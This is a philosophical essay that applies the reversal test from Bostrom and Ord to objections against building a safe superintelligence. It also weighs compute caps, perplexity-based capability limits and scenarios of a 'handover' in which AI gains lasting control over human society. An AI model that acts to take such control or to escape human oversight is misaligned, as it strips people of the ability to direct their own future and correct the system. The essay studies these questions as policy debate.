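# The reversal test as a reply to humanist objections against superintelligence

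## Why would anyone refuse a superintelligence that was safe?

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Several of the largest AI companies intend to build one, and the public argument about whether they should has mostly concerned whether the builders could control it and what would happen to everyone else if they could not. Some critics raise a further, humanist objection, that nobody should build even a safe superintelligence because of what it would do to human life and to people's ability to direct their own affairs. One possible reply uses the reversal test, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord published in 2006 as a way to detect an irrational preference for the status quo. They were writing about the enhancement of human minds, and nobody seems to have published a sustained application of the test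 to superintelligence, so the reply discussed here is a reconstruction.

Definitions of superintelligence differ in how capable the machine must be. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) describes systems that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, which is most naturally read as a comparison with individual people. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) uses a stricter definition, requiring the machine's intelligence to surpass the sum of human intelligence. A machine could meet the first definition without meeting the second. For example, it could be better at chemistry than every living chemist and still get less chemistry done than the whole profession. The humanist objection applies under either definition, but has more force under the stricter one.

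By December 2026, no system had met even the looser definition, but the gap had shrunk quickly. The strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI wrote most of the code at the leading labs. AI had also solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

### "Not yet" and "never"

Some people oppose building superintelligence only until its builders can show that it is safe, while others would refuse it even then. The two groups are hard to tell apart in a petition or an opinion poll because, for now, they recommend the same policy.

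Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen are clear cases of "not yet", because both want superintelligence to arrive more slowly. They belong to the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast, and explained their new plan to a reporter for Axios' *First look* (2026) in July 2026. Kokotajlo argued that delay gives society more time to prepare and to solve the problems that superintelligence brings. Larsen wanted development to take many years, perhaps a decade, instead of one.

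The *Statement on Superintelligence* is less clear-cut than it looks. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported its launch on 22 October 2025, and more than 71,000 people have since signed it. They call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that should not be lifted before there is broad scientific consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably" and strong public buy-in. Most readers have taken this to mean "not yet". Bloomberg described a ban until the technology is safe to deploy, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave the same reading in the title of *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

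But the signatories only say what must happen before the ban ends, and do not promise to end it afterwards. They also require public buy-in, so if most people held the humanist objection, the prohibition would stand even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe. Someone who wants a permanent ban can therefore sign in good conscience. Mowshowitz passes on the organisers' polling figures, in which 64% agreed with the Statement and 5% favoured the status quo, but these do not show how many of the 64% would still object after a proof of safety.

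*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), signed by more than 900 prominent people and 313 organisations, contains both positions. Its signatories repeat the conditional prohibition almost word for word, but they also call human control "non-negotiable" and reject any development that would irreversibly limit people's agency over their future, with no condition for lifting either demand. The prohibition and these demands are consistent only if a superintelligence could be safe and still leave humans in charge. One of the most developed cases against building superintelligence gives reasons to doubt that it could.

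### What Aguirre would forbid, and what he would build

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, makes that case. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he asks governments to close the "gates" to both superintelligence and full AGI. AGI usually stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly the range of a human mind. Aguirre reads the letters as autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argues that the gravest risks arise when one system has all three at or above the level of top human experts.

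His main policy tool is a cap on computation. Advanced AI depends on specialised chips from a handful of firms, so inspectors could count operations far more easily than they could measure intelligence. Under his starting figures, a model's output could draw on at most 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in total, including training, and a system could run at up to 10²⁰ operations per second. He put the training of leading models at 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, which left room for growth of ten to a hundred times. The speed limit matches his rough estimate of what OpenAI's o3 model would have needed to solve a set of abstract puzzles as fast as a competent person. He also wants licensing, and strict liability for systems that combine all three properties, which would make developers liable for harm without proof of fault. He concedes that cheaper hardware and better algorithms will make the caps less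 effective over time.

Much AI would remain legal. Aguirre calls it Tool AI, and in the chapter *Engineering the future* he includes highly capable but narrow systems such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo, passive "oracles" that answer questions without acting, and general assistants at human but not superhuman level. Engineers could also combine these into larger systems whose workings people can follow. For tools that act on their own, he wants an engineer's guarantee, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. On this view, physics does not need an artificial physicist, because physicists exist and can use better tools. He admits that cures for some diseases would come later, and calls that "a real cost".

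Formally, Aguirre's refusal is not permanent. He writes of declining to supplant humanity "at least for a while", and argues that waiting is better than rushing because people can still get the benefits later. He allows that humanity may one day decide to let machines run the world, if people can convince themselves that the machines would do it better and treat them well. But he insists that humanity as a whole should make that choice, deliberately and with a deep scientific understanding of AI.

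His reasons support a stronger conclusion than the one he draws. He writes that many of the risks would remain even after researchers solved alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people want. He compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws required it to do what the fern wants, the fern would control nothing. If he is right, people will never agree that superintelligence can be controlled, and "not yet" means "never" in practice. In his closing chapter, *The choice before us*, he adds an objection that would stand even if a superintelligence passed every safety test. Even in the best outcome, machines would think, plan, decide and create for people, who would live as "spoiled children".

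Aguirre gives reasons to refuse superintelligence permanently, but he does not advocate that himself. Critics more often imply a permanent refusal than endorse one, and it is easier to test their reasons one at a time than to find an author who holds all of them.

### Four claims behind the refusal

Humanists tend to offer four claims together as reasons for refusing a safe superintelligence, but a person can accept any one of them while rejecting the rest.

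Someone might refuse even a safe superintelligence because they think more intelligence makes the world worse. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) argues that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that threatens the existence of the species that has it. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without it, while *Homo sapiens* already faces dangers of its own making after roughly 300,000 years. Klotz accepts that long survival is only one measure of value, and he asks for caution rather than an end to AI research.

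*The attempt is too dangerous.* In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned about advanced AI, expects an "unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. Someone who objects for this reason may have no objection to a superintelligence that was safe.

*Existing human life deserves keeping.* A mother would not exchange her child for a more gifted one, even if she doesn't believe hers is the best child available. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) appeals to this kind of attachment against people she has overheard in San Francisco saying it would be acceptable for humans to disappear if something better replaced them.

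*Humans should direct their own future.* If a foreign governor gave a country honest courts and excellent hospitals, but no citizen could vote the governor out, a citizen might admit that she was better off and still want elections. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* makes this claim about AI when it insists that humans should choose how, and whether, to delegate decisions to it.

Some objections could rest on any of the four claims. For example, Rowson (2026), in *AGI*, makes a judgment about priorities, calling artificial general intelligence the wrong goal for humanity to have chosen and not merely a risky one.

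### Why grant that the system is safe?

This section assumes a superintelligence that kills nobody, deceives nobody, refuses to help anyone who would, and works reliably for human well-being. Nobody knows how to build such a system, but assuming it makes the other objections easier to judge. While danger remains a possible objection, a critic who accepts all four claims can always fall back on it, and nobody, including the critic, can tell whether the other three are reasons to refuse. Assuming safety removes the claim about danger, along with every objection that amounts only to "not yet".

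The question only works if "safe" has a narrow meaning. If it included "under human control", as the Statement's phrase "safely and controllably" might suggest, the worry about who directs the future would disappear by definition without being answered. Aguirre distinguishes obedient AI, which does what its user asks, from sovereign AI, which follows its own goals and constraints for the common good. Either could be safe in the narrow sense, but only obedient AI even appears to leave people in charge. Aguirre suspects that its owner would end up doing little more than clicking to approve its advice.

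Teslo's essay shows how much of the objection remains even if a superintelligence is safe. An employee of a large AI lab told her that he could see no future for humanity except permanent disempowerment under an AI that would, with luck, be benevolent. He did not prefer this, but thought it much better than everyone dying. She also discusses the writer Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, provided people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. Supporters call this a handover, meaning that AI gains lasting control over the direction of human society. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish an AI's benevolence, but she would object even if it were benevolent. She cannot see what democracy would then mean, where most people's consent would come in, or how human beings would remain useful to one another.

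The claim about intelligence itself is a weaker reason to refuse a safe superintelligence, at least in Klotz's version. He argues that even a well-aligned AGI would inherit the tendency of intelligence to endanger its possessor. If we assume full safety, we assume this does not happen, so his objection is still about danger, though from a deeper source than faulty programming. A humanist who wants to keep the claim has to argue that more intelligence would spoil something other than survival. Aguirre's picture of spoiled children might be an example.

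Few people who fear a more intelligent world would want a less intelligent one. If they think either change would make the world worse, they need to explain why the amount of intelligence that happens to exist today is the best.

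## How does the reversal test work?

The demand for that explanation comes from *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord 2006), a paper about human minds. Bostrom and Ord suppose that scientists have developed a medically safe and affordable way to raise human intelligence. They use genetic engineering as an example, but the argument does not depend on the method. They also do not assume that intelligence is a single thing, and a reader can substitute memory, verbal fluency or musical talent.

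"The Reversal Test" addresses only whether making people cleverer would have good long-term consequences on balance, which nobody can work out with any rigour. Even if biologists understood the immediate effects, they could not predict how a cleverer population would change its politics and culture over a century. Someone who could predict all of it might still not know whether to call it an improvement. People face both kinds of uncertainty when they marry or back a major social reform, and they decide partly by intuition because they have no alternative.

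If a judgment relies this heavily on intuition, removing a bias from that intuition may improve the judgment more than gathering further facts would. Bostrom and Ord suspect status quo bias, which they define as an irrational preference for the status quo. Psychologists and economists have reported this bias in many experiments, so it would be surprising if it did not also affect ethical judgments.

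### The objections to a safe enhancement

Many people think raising intelligence would make the world worse even if the method were safe. Some fear that smarter people would get bored sooner, compete harder or invent deadlier weapons. Others expect enhanced people to oppress everyone else, or parents to become less accepting of the children they have.

Some critics also doubt that the benefits would be large. Bostrom and Ord quote Søren Holm, who argued that a better trait raises a person's social status only while most other people lack it. Holm asked what the status of Eton, Oxford and Cambridge would be if everyone could go there. They also quote Kean Birch, who argued that if all parents selected for intelligence, no child would gain an advantage over any other.

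Defenders of enhancement find these arguments puzzling because nearly everyone approves of education, which is also meant to make people think better, and hardly anyone says that literacy became worthless once most people could read. Each side can accuse the other of bias, the critics against new things and the defenders towards them, so the accusation doesn't settle the dispute. Bostrom and Ord wanted a way to judge between the two sets of intuitions without starting from either.

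### The test, step by step

The reversal test is to ask whether the consequences would be good on balance if an equally safe technique lowered everyone's intelligence. Most people who object to raising intelligence would presumably object to this too, which commits them to the rather odd view that human intelligence happens to be at a local optimum.

The same question works for any parameter, meaning a quantity that can go up or down. In general form, the test runs as follows:

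1. Someone proposes to change a parameter in one direction, and a critic judges that the overall consequences would be bad.
2. The critic considers a change to the same parameter in the opposite direction.
3. If the critic thinks that this would also have bad consequences overall, the critic takes on the burden of proof, and has to explain why no change to the parameter would improve matters.
4. If the critic cannot explain it, other people have reason to suspect status quo bias.

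The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2012) gives an everyday example. A government proposes to raise a speed limit from 60 to 70 miles per hour. Most people think this would be bad, but when asked, they say that 50 wouldn't be better either. They then have to explain what is so good about 60. They may have a reason, such as that engineers designed the bends in the road for that speed. If they can say only that they are used to 60, familiarity seems to have produced their original judgment.

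The third step changes who has to justify their position, even though the test only requires people to have reasons for their beliefs, which they should have anyway. In most policy arguments, the people who want a change have to justify it, while those who resist only have to criticize it. Under the test, someone who resists change in both directions has to justify the present state.

Philosophical Disquisitions sensibly adds to the original wording the condition that people who propose a change must first offer some reason for it. Otherwise anyone could demand a defence of the current length of the school day just by suggesting a longer one. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, likewise argues that the wording needs to change and the burden of proof needs to be clarified.

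A critic who hears the question may also come to favour the increase. Bostrom and Ord infer that bias must have affected her earlier judgment, since the test is meant to remove bias. This seems hasty, because the question might instead have reminded her of something she had overlooked, such as how much she would mind losing a little of her own intelligence. Her earlier judgment would then have been careless, but not necessarily biased towards the status quo.

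### Why a local optimum would be a coincidence

A parameter is at a local optimum when a small change in either direction would make things worse. On a long path through hills, one direction leads up and the other leads down at almost every point. If a walker in thick fog says she must be at a summit without having taken a step either way, her companions may reasonably ask how she knows.

Bostrom and Ord defend the shift in the burden of proof by arguing that a continuous parameter can take a wide range of values, only a tiny subset of which can be local optima. Until someone gives a reason to think otherwise, it is therefore implausible that the actual value happens to be one of them.

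A made-up formula shows how the reasoning goes. Suppose that the value of the world depends on average intelligence, x, according to

V(x) = −(x − 7)²

Suppose, in arbitrary units, that the best possible average level of intelligence is 7, where the value of the world is 0, and that the world gets worse the further intelligence is from 7. Suppose also that the average is now 4 and the value of the world is −9. If intelligence fell to 3, the value would drop to −16. If it rose to 5, the value would increase to −4. A critic who says that both changes would make the world worse is mistakenly treating 4 as the best level.

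The critic is right about the decrease, and she may also be right that a world at 5 would lack some good things that people enjoy at 4. But a change can bring real losses and still be an improvement. She is mistaken about the balance of gains and losses, which is what V measures.

The same result holds for small changes. The slope of the curve is V′(x) = −2(x − 7), which equals 6 when x is 4. Wherever the slope is positive, a small increase improves things and a small decrease harms them. On a smooth curve, small moves in both directions can be harmful only where the slope is zero, which on this curve happens only at 7. More complicated curves can have several peaks, and a society might be at a minor one, far from a much higher one. But the peaks are still isolated points, so most values are not peaks.

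The test is useful because it does not require the formula, which nobody knows in real life. It relies only on the critic's own two verdicts and the general fact that peaks are rare. If the present is not at a peak, and a small decrease would make the world worse, then on a smooth curve a small increase must make it better. So the more confident people are that losing intelligence would be bad, the more reason they have to think that gaining some would be good. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the case for genetic cognitive enhancement is much stronger than most people realise.

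This conclusion depends on nothing having steered the parameter towards its best value. A householder who says that her living room would be worse if it were either warmer or cooler is probably right, because she set the thermostat herself. For human traits, evolution is the obvious candidate for such steering, and Bostrom and Ord accept that it may well have produced the best ratio of heart size to body size. They deny that it did the same for intelligence. They also reject defences of the present level of intelligence that appeal to transition costs, to risk, or to the view that morality concerns only benefits to people who will exist anyway.

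### When the present is worth keeping

Shifting the burden of proof does not show that a change would be good, because the critic may be able to meet that burden. Bostrom and Ord offer height as a case where she probably could. Suppose an intervention would make everyone four inches taller. Clothes, vehicles and buildings fit people of the present size, so the change would cost something. Since everyone would grow by the same amount, it would have no obvious benefit to offset that cost. It is therefore reasonable to leave average height where it is.

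This defence does not require anyone to believe that people are now the ideal height. In the formula, moving from 4 to 5 gains 5 points of value. If V left out the losses involved in getting there, and those came to 6 points, a sensible person would reject the increase. She would also reject the decrease, even though she knew the peak was at 7. Someone who opposes both changes may therefore be objecting to the transition rather than the result, and the test allows her to give that reason.

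"The Reversal Test: Eliminating Status Quo Bias in Applied Ethics" extends the height example to two stages. If something threatened to make people shorter, there might be reason to give out growth hormone, and if the threat later disappeared, there might be reason to stop giving it, to keep people from growing taller. A person who says this is attached to the present average, because she would act to keep it whether people were about to become shorter or taller. The paper turns this kind of two-stage question into a stronger version of the test, the double reversal test. It also concedes that the example is unrealistic, since people have in fact grown taller because they eat better, and nobody should want to stop that.

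Inequality is a harder case. Suppose only the rich could afford the enhancement, and a critic objects that it would widen the gap between them and everyone else. Bostrom and Ord ask whether it would be good if the rich instead suffered slight brain damage. Few people would welcome this, even though it would narrow the gap, so the critic must explain why the cognitive ability of the rich is best left exactly as it is. Bostrom and Ord add that expensive AIDS treatments do not reach everyone who needs them, and that for a long time only elites learned to read, but it does not follow that the world would be better if nobody had the treatments or that nobody should have learned to read.

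They notice, however, that their argument does not work for everyone. If a person's welfare is exactly average, raising her abilities would put her ahead of others and lowering them would put her behind, so either change would make society less equal. Her current level is therefore a local optimum for equality, and this is no coincidence, because any departure from the average creates a gap by definition. An egalitarian could give a good reason for opposing both changes, but would still have to weigh equality against what the person and others would gain from the increase.

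The test also requires a parameter that can be increased or decreased. A government deciding how much to redistribute can consider redistributing more or less than it does now. A person deciding whether to tell a friend a secret has no obvious opposite to consider, unless she can redescribe the decision as a choice about how open to be. Bostrom and Ord say that the method applies in principle wherever people want to evaluate a change to a continuous parameter, and that its usefulness will vary from case to case.

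### Objections that rest on duties

Bostrom and Ord set the most important limit at the start. They evaluate consequences and leave open whether there are also deontological constraints, which are moral rules that forbid certain acts even when those acts would lead to a better outcome.

A surgeon who refuses to operate on a patient's brain without consent would refuse either to raise or to lower the patient's intelligence. If given the reversal test, she could answer that she has no opinion about how intelligent the patient ought to be. She rejects both changes because the patient has not consented, not because she thinks the present level is best, so accusing her of status quo bias would be a mistake.

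Some opponents of genetic engineering argue that altering the genes of future people is an unjustifiable "tyranny" of the living over the unborn, a view for which the paper cites the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. If such tyranny is wrong in itself, it is wrong whether the alteration makes people more intelligent or less.

Bostrom and Ord admit that they cannot fully address duty-based objections, but these objections often contain claims about consequences, which people can check for bias. For example, a critic may say that one generation should not gain more control over the next. The amount of control is a parameter, and parents already have a good deal of it. They choose their partners, decide when to have children, screen embryos, eat well or badly during pregnancy, and bring their children up. A critic who thinks more control would be bad should also say whether less would be good.

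### Accepting the reverse change

A critic who says yes to that question passes the test without having to explain why the present would be a local optimum, because she thinks the world has already gone too far in the proposed direction.

The political philosopher Sandel (2004) seems to be such a critic in *The Case Against Perfection*. He believes that parents should accept their children as gifts and not treat them as products of design. He agrees with the theologian William F. May that parenthood teaches an "openness to the unbidden", and he thinks genetic enhancement would destroy this openness.

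Defenders of enhancement reply that parents already shape their children with private tutors, piano lessons and courses for university entrance tests, and that nobody minds. Sandel agrees that such training is similar in spirit to genetic enhancement, but concludes that something is wrong with the training too. He complains of "hyperparenting", of parents bent on making champions of their children, and of students who take stimulants to do better in exams. If he had accepted tutors and objected only to genetic enhancement, he would have been defending the present amount of parental control. But he wants parents to have less of this kind of control than they have now, so Bostrom and Ord say that his view may pass the test.

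Sandel thinks parents have an obligation to help their children discover and develop their talents, and he has no objection to curing disease. A curve for parental control as he sees it would peak below the present level but well above zero. A critic can pass the test without wanting to go all the way in the opposite direction.

Passing the test removes one reason to doubt his view, but he still has to show that families and societies would be better off with less control. His main argument is that people who regard their talents as good luck have a reason to share the rewards with the less lucky, and that this feeling would fade if parents chose their children's talents. This last claim is a prediction about human psychology and could turn out to be false.

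The example also shows how much the test depends on the choice of parameter. Sandel writes that his deepest objection is to the attitude that enhancement expresses, not to the perfection that parents seek, so he is not complaining about the level of intelligence. If the test were applied to intelligence, he might seem to be defending the present level, because nothing in his essay suggests he thinks children should be less intelligent. Anyone who applies the test to a critic first has to find out which quantity the critic thinks there is, or would be, too much of.

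The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the US government, came very close to applying the reversal test to its own view. Bostrom and Ord recount that the Council's report *Beyond Therapy* expressed many reservations about using medicine to lengthen healthy human life. The Council then observed that if too long a life might be worth less, people might wonder whether lifespans had already grown too long, and whether it would be right to undo some of the past century's gains.

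In the next paragraph the Council said that it would not favour shorter lives, and denied that it took the present average to be ideal. It added that life expectancy in the United States had risen by thirty years in a century while the maximum human lifespan had hardly changed, but it did not pursue the subject further. Saving people from early death is different from enabling them to live to 150, but this does not answer the question, since one can ask about the maximum as easily as about the average. Would it be better if nobody could live past 90? If not, and if it would also be worse for people to reach 150, then the Council needed to argue that the present maximum is about right.

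The Council described possible problems with much longer lives but did not conclude that such lives would be worse overall. The reversal test applies only to someone who has drawn that conclusion. A person can list the drawbacks of living to 150 without having any view about the ideal lifespan, but if she says that people should refuse the extra years because of those drawbacks, she has to say whether people should also live shorter lives than they do now.

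## Whose intelligence does the test measure once machines are added?

Humanists who oppose a safe superintelligence rarely want people to become less clever, and a defender of superintelligence can use this pair of judgments to accuse them of status quo bias. Written out, the accusation is:

1. The humanist judges that adding a safe superintelligence would make the world worse on balance.
2. She also judges that the world would be worse if it had less intelligence than it has now.
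3. Both judgments are about one parameter, the amount of intelligence in the world.
4. Few values of a parameter are local optima, so someone who thinks it should go neither up nor down has to explain why its present value is best.
5. If she cannot explain it, other people have reason to suspect her of status quo bias.

The last two steps come from Bostrom and Ord, but the claim about a single parameter does not, because in their case the increase and the decrease both happened to the same people. Here, someone who imagines a less intelligent world probably imagines slower and more forgetful people, while someone who imagines a superintelligence imagines a machine. The humanist has rejected both an increase and a decrease only if the same quantity falls in the first case and rises in the second.

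### One scale, four quantities

There is a reasonable case for measuring people and machines on the same scale. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) report that AI researchers' concepts of machine intelligence converge on the ability to achieve goals in a wide variety of environments. They call this "optimization power" and apply it to any agent, whether human, animal or machine.

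Even if human and machine intelligence can be measured on the same scale, they don't form a single parameter. People and buildings can both be measured in metres, but building a tower doesn't make anyone taller. "The amount of intelligence in the world" could mean the average ability of humans, the total ability of humans and machines, the ability of the most able agent, or the human share of the total.

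Suppose a world contains 100 people with 1 unit of ability each. In one future, engineers add a machine with 900 units. In another, doctors raise every person to 10 units, which is a larger version of the change Bostrom and Ord discussed.

| Quantity | Now | Machine added | People enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human ability | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Total ability | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ability of the most able agent | 1 | 900 | 10 |
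| Human share of the total | 100% | 10% | 100% |

The units are made up, and nobody knows how to add one mind's ability to another's. Still, the two futures have the same total and differ in every other row. Enhancement makes each person ten times as able, while the machine leaves everyone as they were. An average over all agents would also hide this difference, because including the machine brings the average to about 9.9, nearly the same as in the enhanced population.

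If the parameter is average human ability, the accusation of status quo bias fails. The humanist thinks a fall in that average would be bad, but a superintelligence would not by itself raise it. She could consistently support human enhancement and oppose the machine.

Total ability rises when engineers add the machine, but probably no one cares about the total for its own sake. Adding 900 ordinary people would also bring it to 1,000. If ten of the original 100 people had never been born, the total would be 10% lower, but anyone who regretted this would presumably regret the missing people rather than the lower total.

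The defender of the reversal test has a stronger case if the test measures the intelligence of the most able agent. Hardly anyone thinks the world would improve if its best doctor or mathematician were slightly worse, and a superintelligence would raise the top level of ability. A humanist who opposes both lowering and raising that level therefore has to explain why. She might answer that the most able person has always been one among many and has depended on the rest, whereas in the example the top agent's share of the world's ability rises from 1% to 90%.

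When only humans have intelligence, their share of the total is 100% and cannot rise, so there is no reverse change to consider. Machines already have some intelligence, so the human share could now rise if they became less capable or people became more capable. This does not settle whether the share has value in itself. But improving a machine raises total intelligence and lowers the human share, whereas enhancing people raises the total and, if there are no machines, leaves the share at 100%.

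A defender could reply that it doesn't matter who has the intelligence as long as someone solves the problems. That is true of some benefits of greater intelligence that Bostrom and Ord list, such as cures for diseases and relief from poverty, because a patient does not need to understand a drug for it to work. It is less clearly true of others they list, such as literature, music, humour and poetry. A machine could write better poems, but people who were no better at understanding them might get little from the improvement. If people became less intelligent, they would lose both kinds of benefit, while a superintelligence would mainly provide more of the first kind. A humanist who objects to the decrease therefore has some reason to welcome the machine, but less than her accusers assume.

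The reversal test still has some force against her, though. If better machines bring more cures but a smaller human share, that trade-off alone gives no reason to think today's level is the best balance between the two.

### Can one quantity change by itself?

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science, would object to the test whichever of the four quantities it measured. In *If and Then* (2007), he accuses Bostrom and Ord of offering a false choice between believing that human nature is already at its optimum and endorsing cognitive enhancement. He denies that a human being is a collection of parameters that someone could optimise separately.

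He also thinks Bostrom and Ord put the burden of proof on the wrong side. People who want action on global warming have to produce evidence that the threat is real, but he complains that Bostrom and Ord instead require people who decline to prepare for an unknowable future to justify themselves. He compares this to creationists demanding absolute proof from evolutionary biologists.

The choice is less stark than Nordmann suggests, because Bostrom and Ord accept other answers, such as transition costs in the case of height. They also do not have to assume that changing one ability has no effect on the others. They judge an intervention by all its consequences, so if a better memory made people miserable, that would count against the intervention.

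But Nordmann's point about isolation does reveal a way for a critic to reject both changes without bias. Let x be the ability of machines and y the ability of people and their institutions to understand and supervise them, and suppose that

V(x, y) = y − (x − y)²

The value of this world rises with human understanding and falls as the gap between people and machines widens. If human understanding and machine ability are both 4, the value is 4. If machine ability alone moves to 5 or 3, the value drops to 3. The present level of machine ability is a local optimum because people have adapted to the machines they have. Yet if both human understanding and machine ability rise to 5, the value rises to 5.

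On these assumptions, a humanist would be right to oppose more capable machines today, but not permanently. To defend permanent opposition, she would have to argue that human understanding cannot keep up beyond some point. Aguirre makes this kind of argument with his analogy of a fern in charge of General Motors.

Nordmann's broader complaint was that ethicists waste scarce attention on incredible futures. One of his examples was Bostrom's warning that ruling out human-level AI by 2050 would be a big assumption. The complaint is much weaker now that the heads of AI companies are proposing limits on superintelligence.

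Nordmann draws another distinction that has become more relevant, between technologies such as plumbing, which make the world manageable for people with limited abilities, and visions of removing those limits. A superintelligence would leave people's own limits in place, so in that respect it resembles plumbing. But Nordmann also criticises the visionaries for wanting to free people from the need to use their native intelligence and ingenuity, and a superintelligence could do that more thoroughly than any enhancement.

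### What "superhuman" leaves out

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to the ranking itself. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) recounts asking Yoshua Bengio at a conference in September 2023 how a system without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, has warned that humans could lose control to superhuman AI. Vallor agrees with him that it is dangerous to put powerful, unreliable systems into critical infrastructure and defence. She worries that calling such systems superhuman hides what people care about in being human and encourages people to think less of their own agency.

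One reply, which Vallor quotes, is that if the brain is a machine, a silicon machine should be able to perform the same computations. That may be true, but it does not show that the silicon machine would feel anything, or that present systems do.

The defender would do better to give up the word "superhuman". Superintelligence is usually defined by performance, and a machine with no inner life could still find a cure for a disease. AI systems have become far more capable since Vallor wrote, but that does not refute her point that superior performance is not the same as being more than human.

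Giving up the word does have a drawback. Muehlhauser and Helm observe that people overwhelmingly associate intelligence with other good traits, and tend to assume that anyone with more intelligence also has more of those traits. They warn that a machine could be extremely good at achieving its goals without being modest or honest. So someone who says that a less intelligent world would be worse may be thinking of wit, good judgment and understanding as well as the ability to achieve goals.

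A defender of the test who uses "intelligence" to mean only the ability to achieve goals has to repeat the question in those terms. Would it be bad if the world had less power to achieve goals, but its people were just as wise and kind as before? Many would still say yes, because there would be fewer cures, but perhaps with less confidence, because there would also be fewer effective weapons.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

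AI companies have recently run into the same difficulty while trying to agree on a limit. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman say they want AI companies to agree on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding, so part of their concern would remain even if the AI were assumed to be safe.

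In the example, they would be regulating the gap between the machine's 900 units and each person's 1. That gap would narrow if the machine's intelligence fell or people's intelligence rose. If doctors raised all 100 people to 9 units each, the human share would go from 10% to 50% with no change to the machine.

As a shared measure they suggest perplexity, which they call their "closest approximation of model IQ". It describes how well a model predicts text. If a passage has N words, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came in position i, then

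perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower scores are better. Developers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and in practice they compute it over fragments of words rather than whole words.

A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had made the case for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argued that modern AI methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. If so, it makes sense to track how well the model predicts. He also published OpenAI's scores and proposed common limits based on loss together with other measurements.

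Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published his company's scores in return and called loss an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss describes a model after pretraining, when it has only learned to predict text. It therefore misses what the model gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward the model for tasks such as solving problems and writing code. Companies could also change their scores by adjusting how they train or test a model. And a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

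Kaplan's figures show how far the measures can diverge. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of general capability. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (about 0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score (137 against 149).

This last pair complicates the reversal test. A move from o3 to GPT-4.5 increases intelligence as measured by loss but decreases it as measured by the index. Anyone applying the test has to decide which direction counts as an increase before asking a critic about the opposite one.

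A limit on loss would also be incomplete, since models can improve without lowering their loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models with published weights, the numbers that training produces. He estimated that capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as the overall trend for the best such models. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, which he doubts we can assume, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

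Counting computation, as Aguirre proposes, has a similar weakness. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), quotes Anthropic's Sam McCandlish as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is less than a tenth of Aguirre's cap.

Kaplan would use several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are sensible for safety, since each tracks something people have reason to fear. None of them shows how much intelligence the world should contain, which a humanist would need to know, and Altman and Brockman do not claim that perplexity does. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) notes that Altman and Brockman leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed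 human intelligence, and do not say where the first limit should be.

### Which status quo?

Even with an agreed measure, it would be unclear what counts as the status quo. Bostrom and Ord point out that it can mean the present value of a parameter or whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. The two are unlikely to differ much over a few years for average human intelligence, but they can differ substantially within months for AI.

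Suppose machine ability stands at 50 units today and will reach 900 in ten years if governments do nothing. A humanist who wants to keep it at 50 would have to change the course of events, while a company that wants 900 would let them continue. Each could accuse the other of being attached to the status quo, because the humanist wants to preserve the present level of ability and the company wants to preserve the present course.

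Today's level of AI is hard to define. 机器之心 noticed that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. A treaty to freeze AI at its present level could apply to the models the public can use or to those inside the companies.

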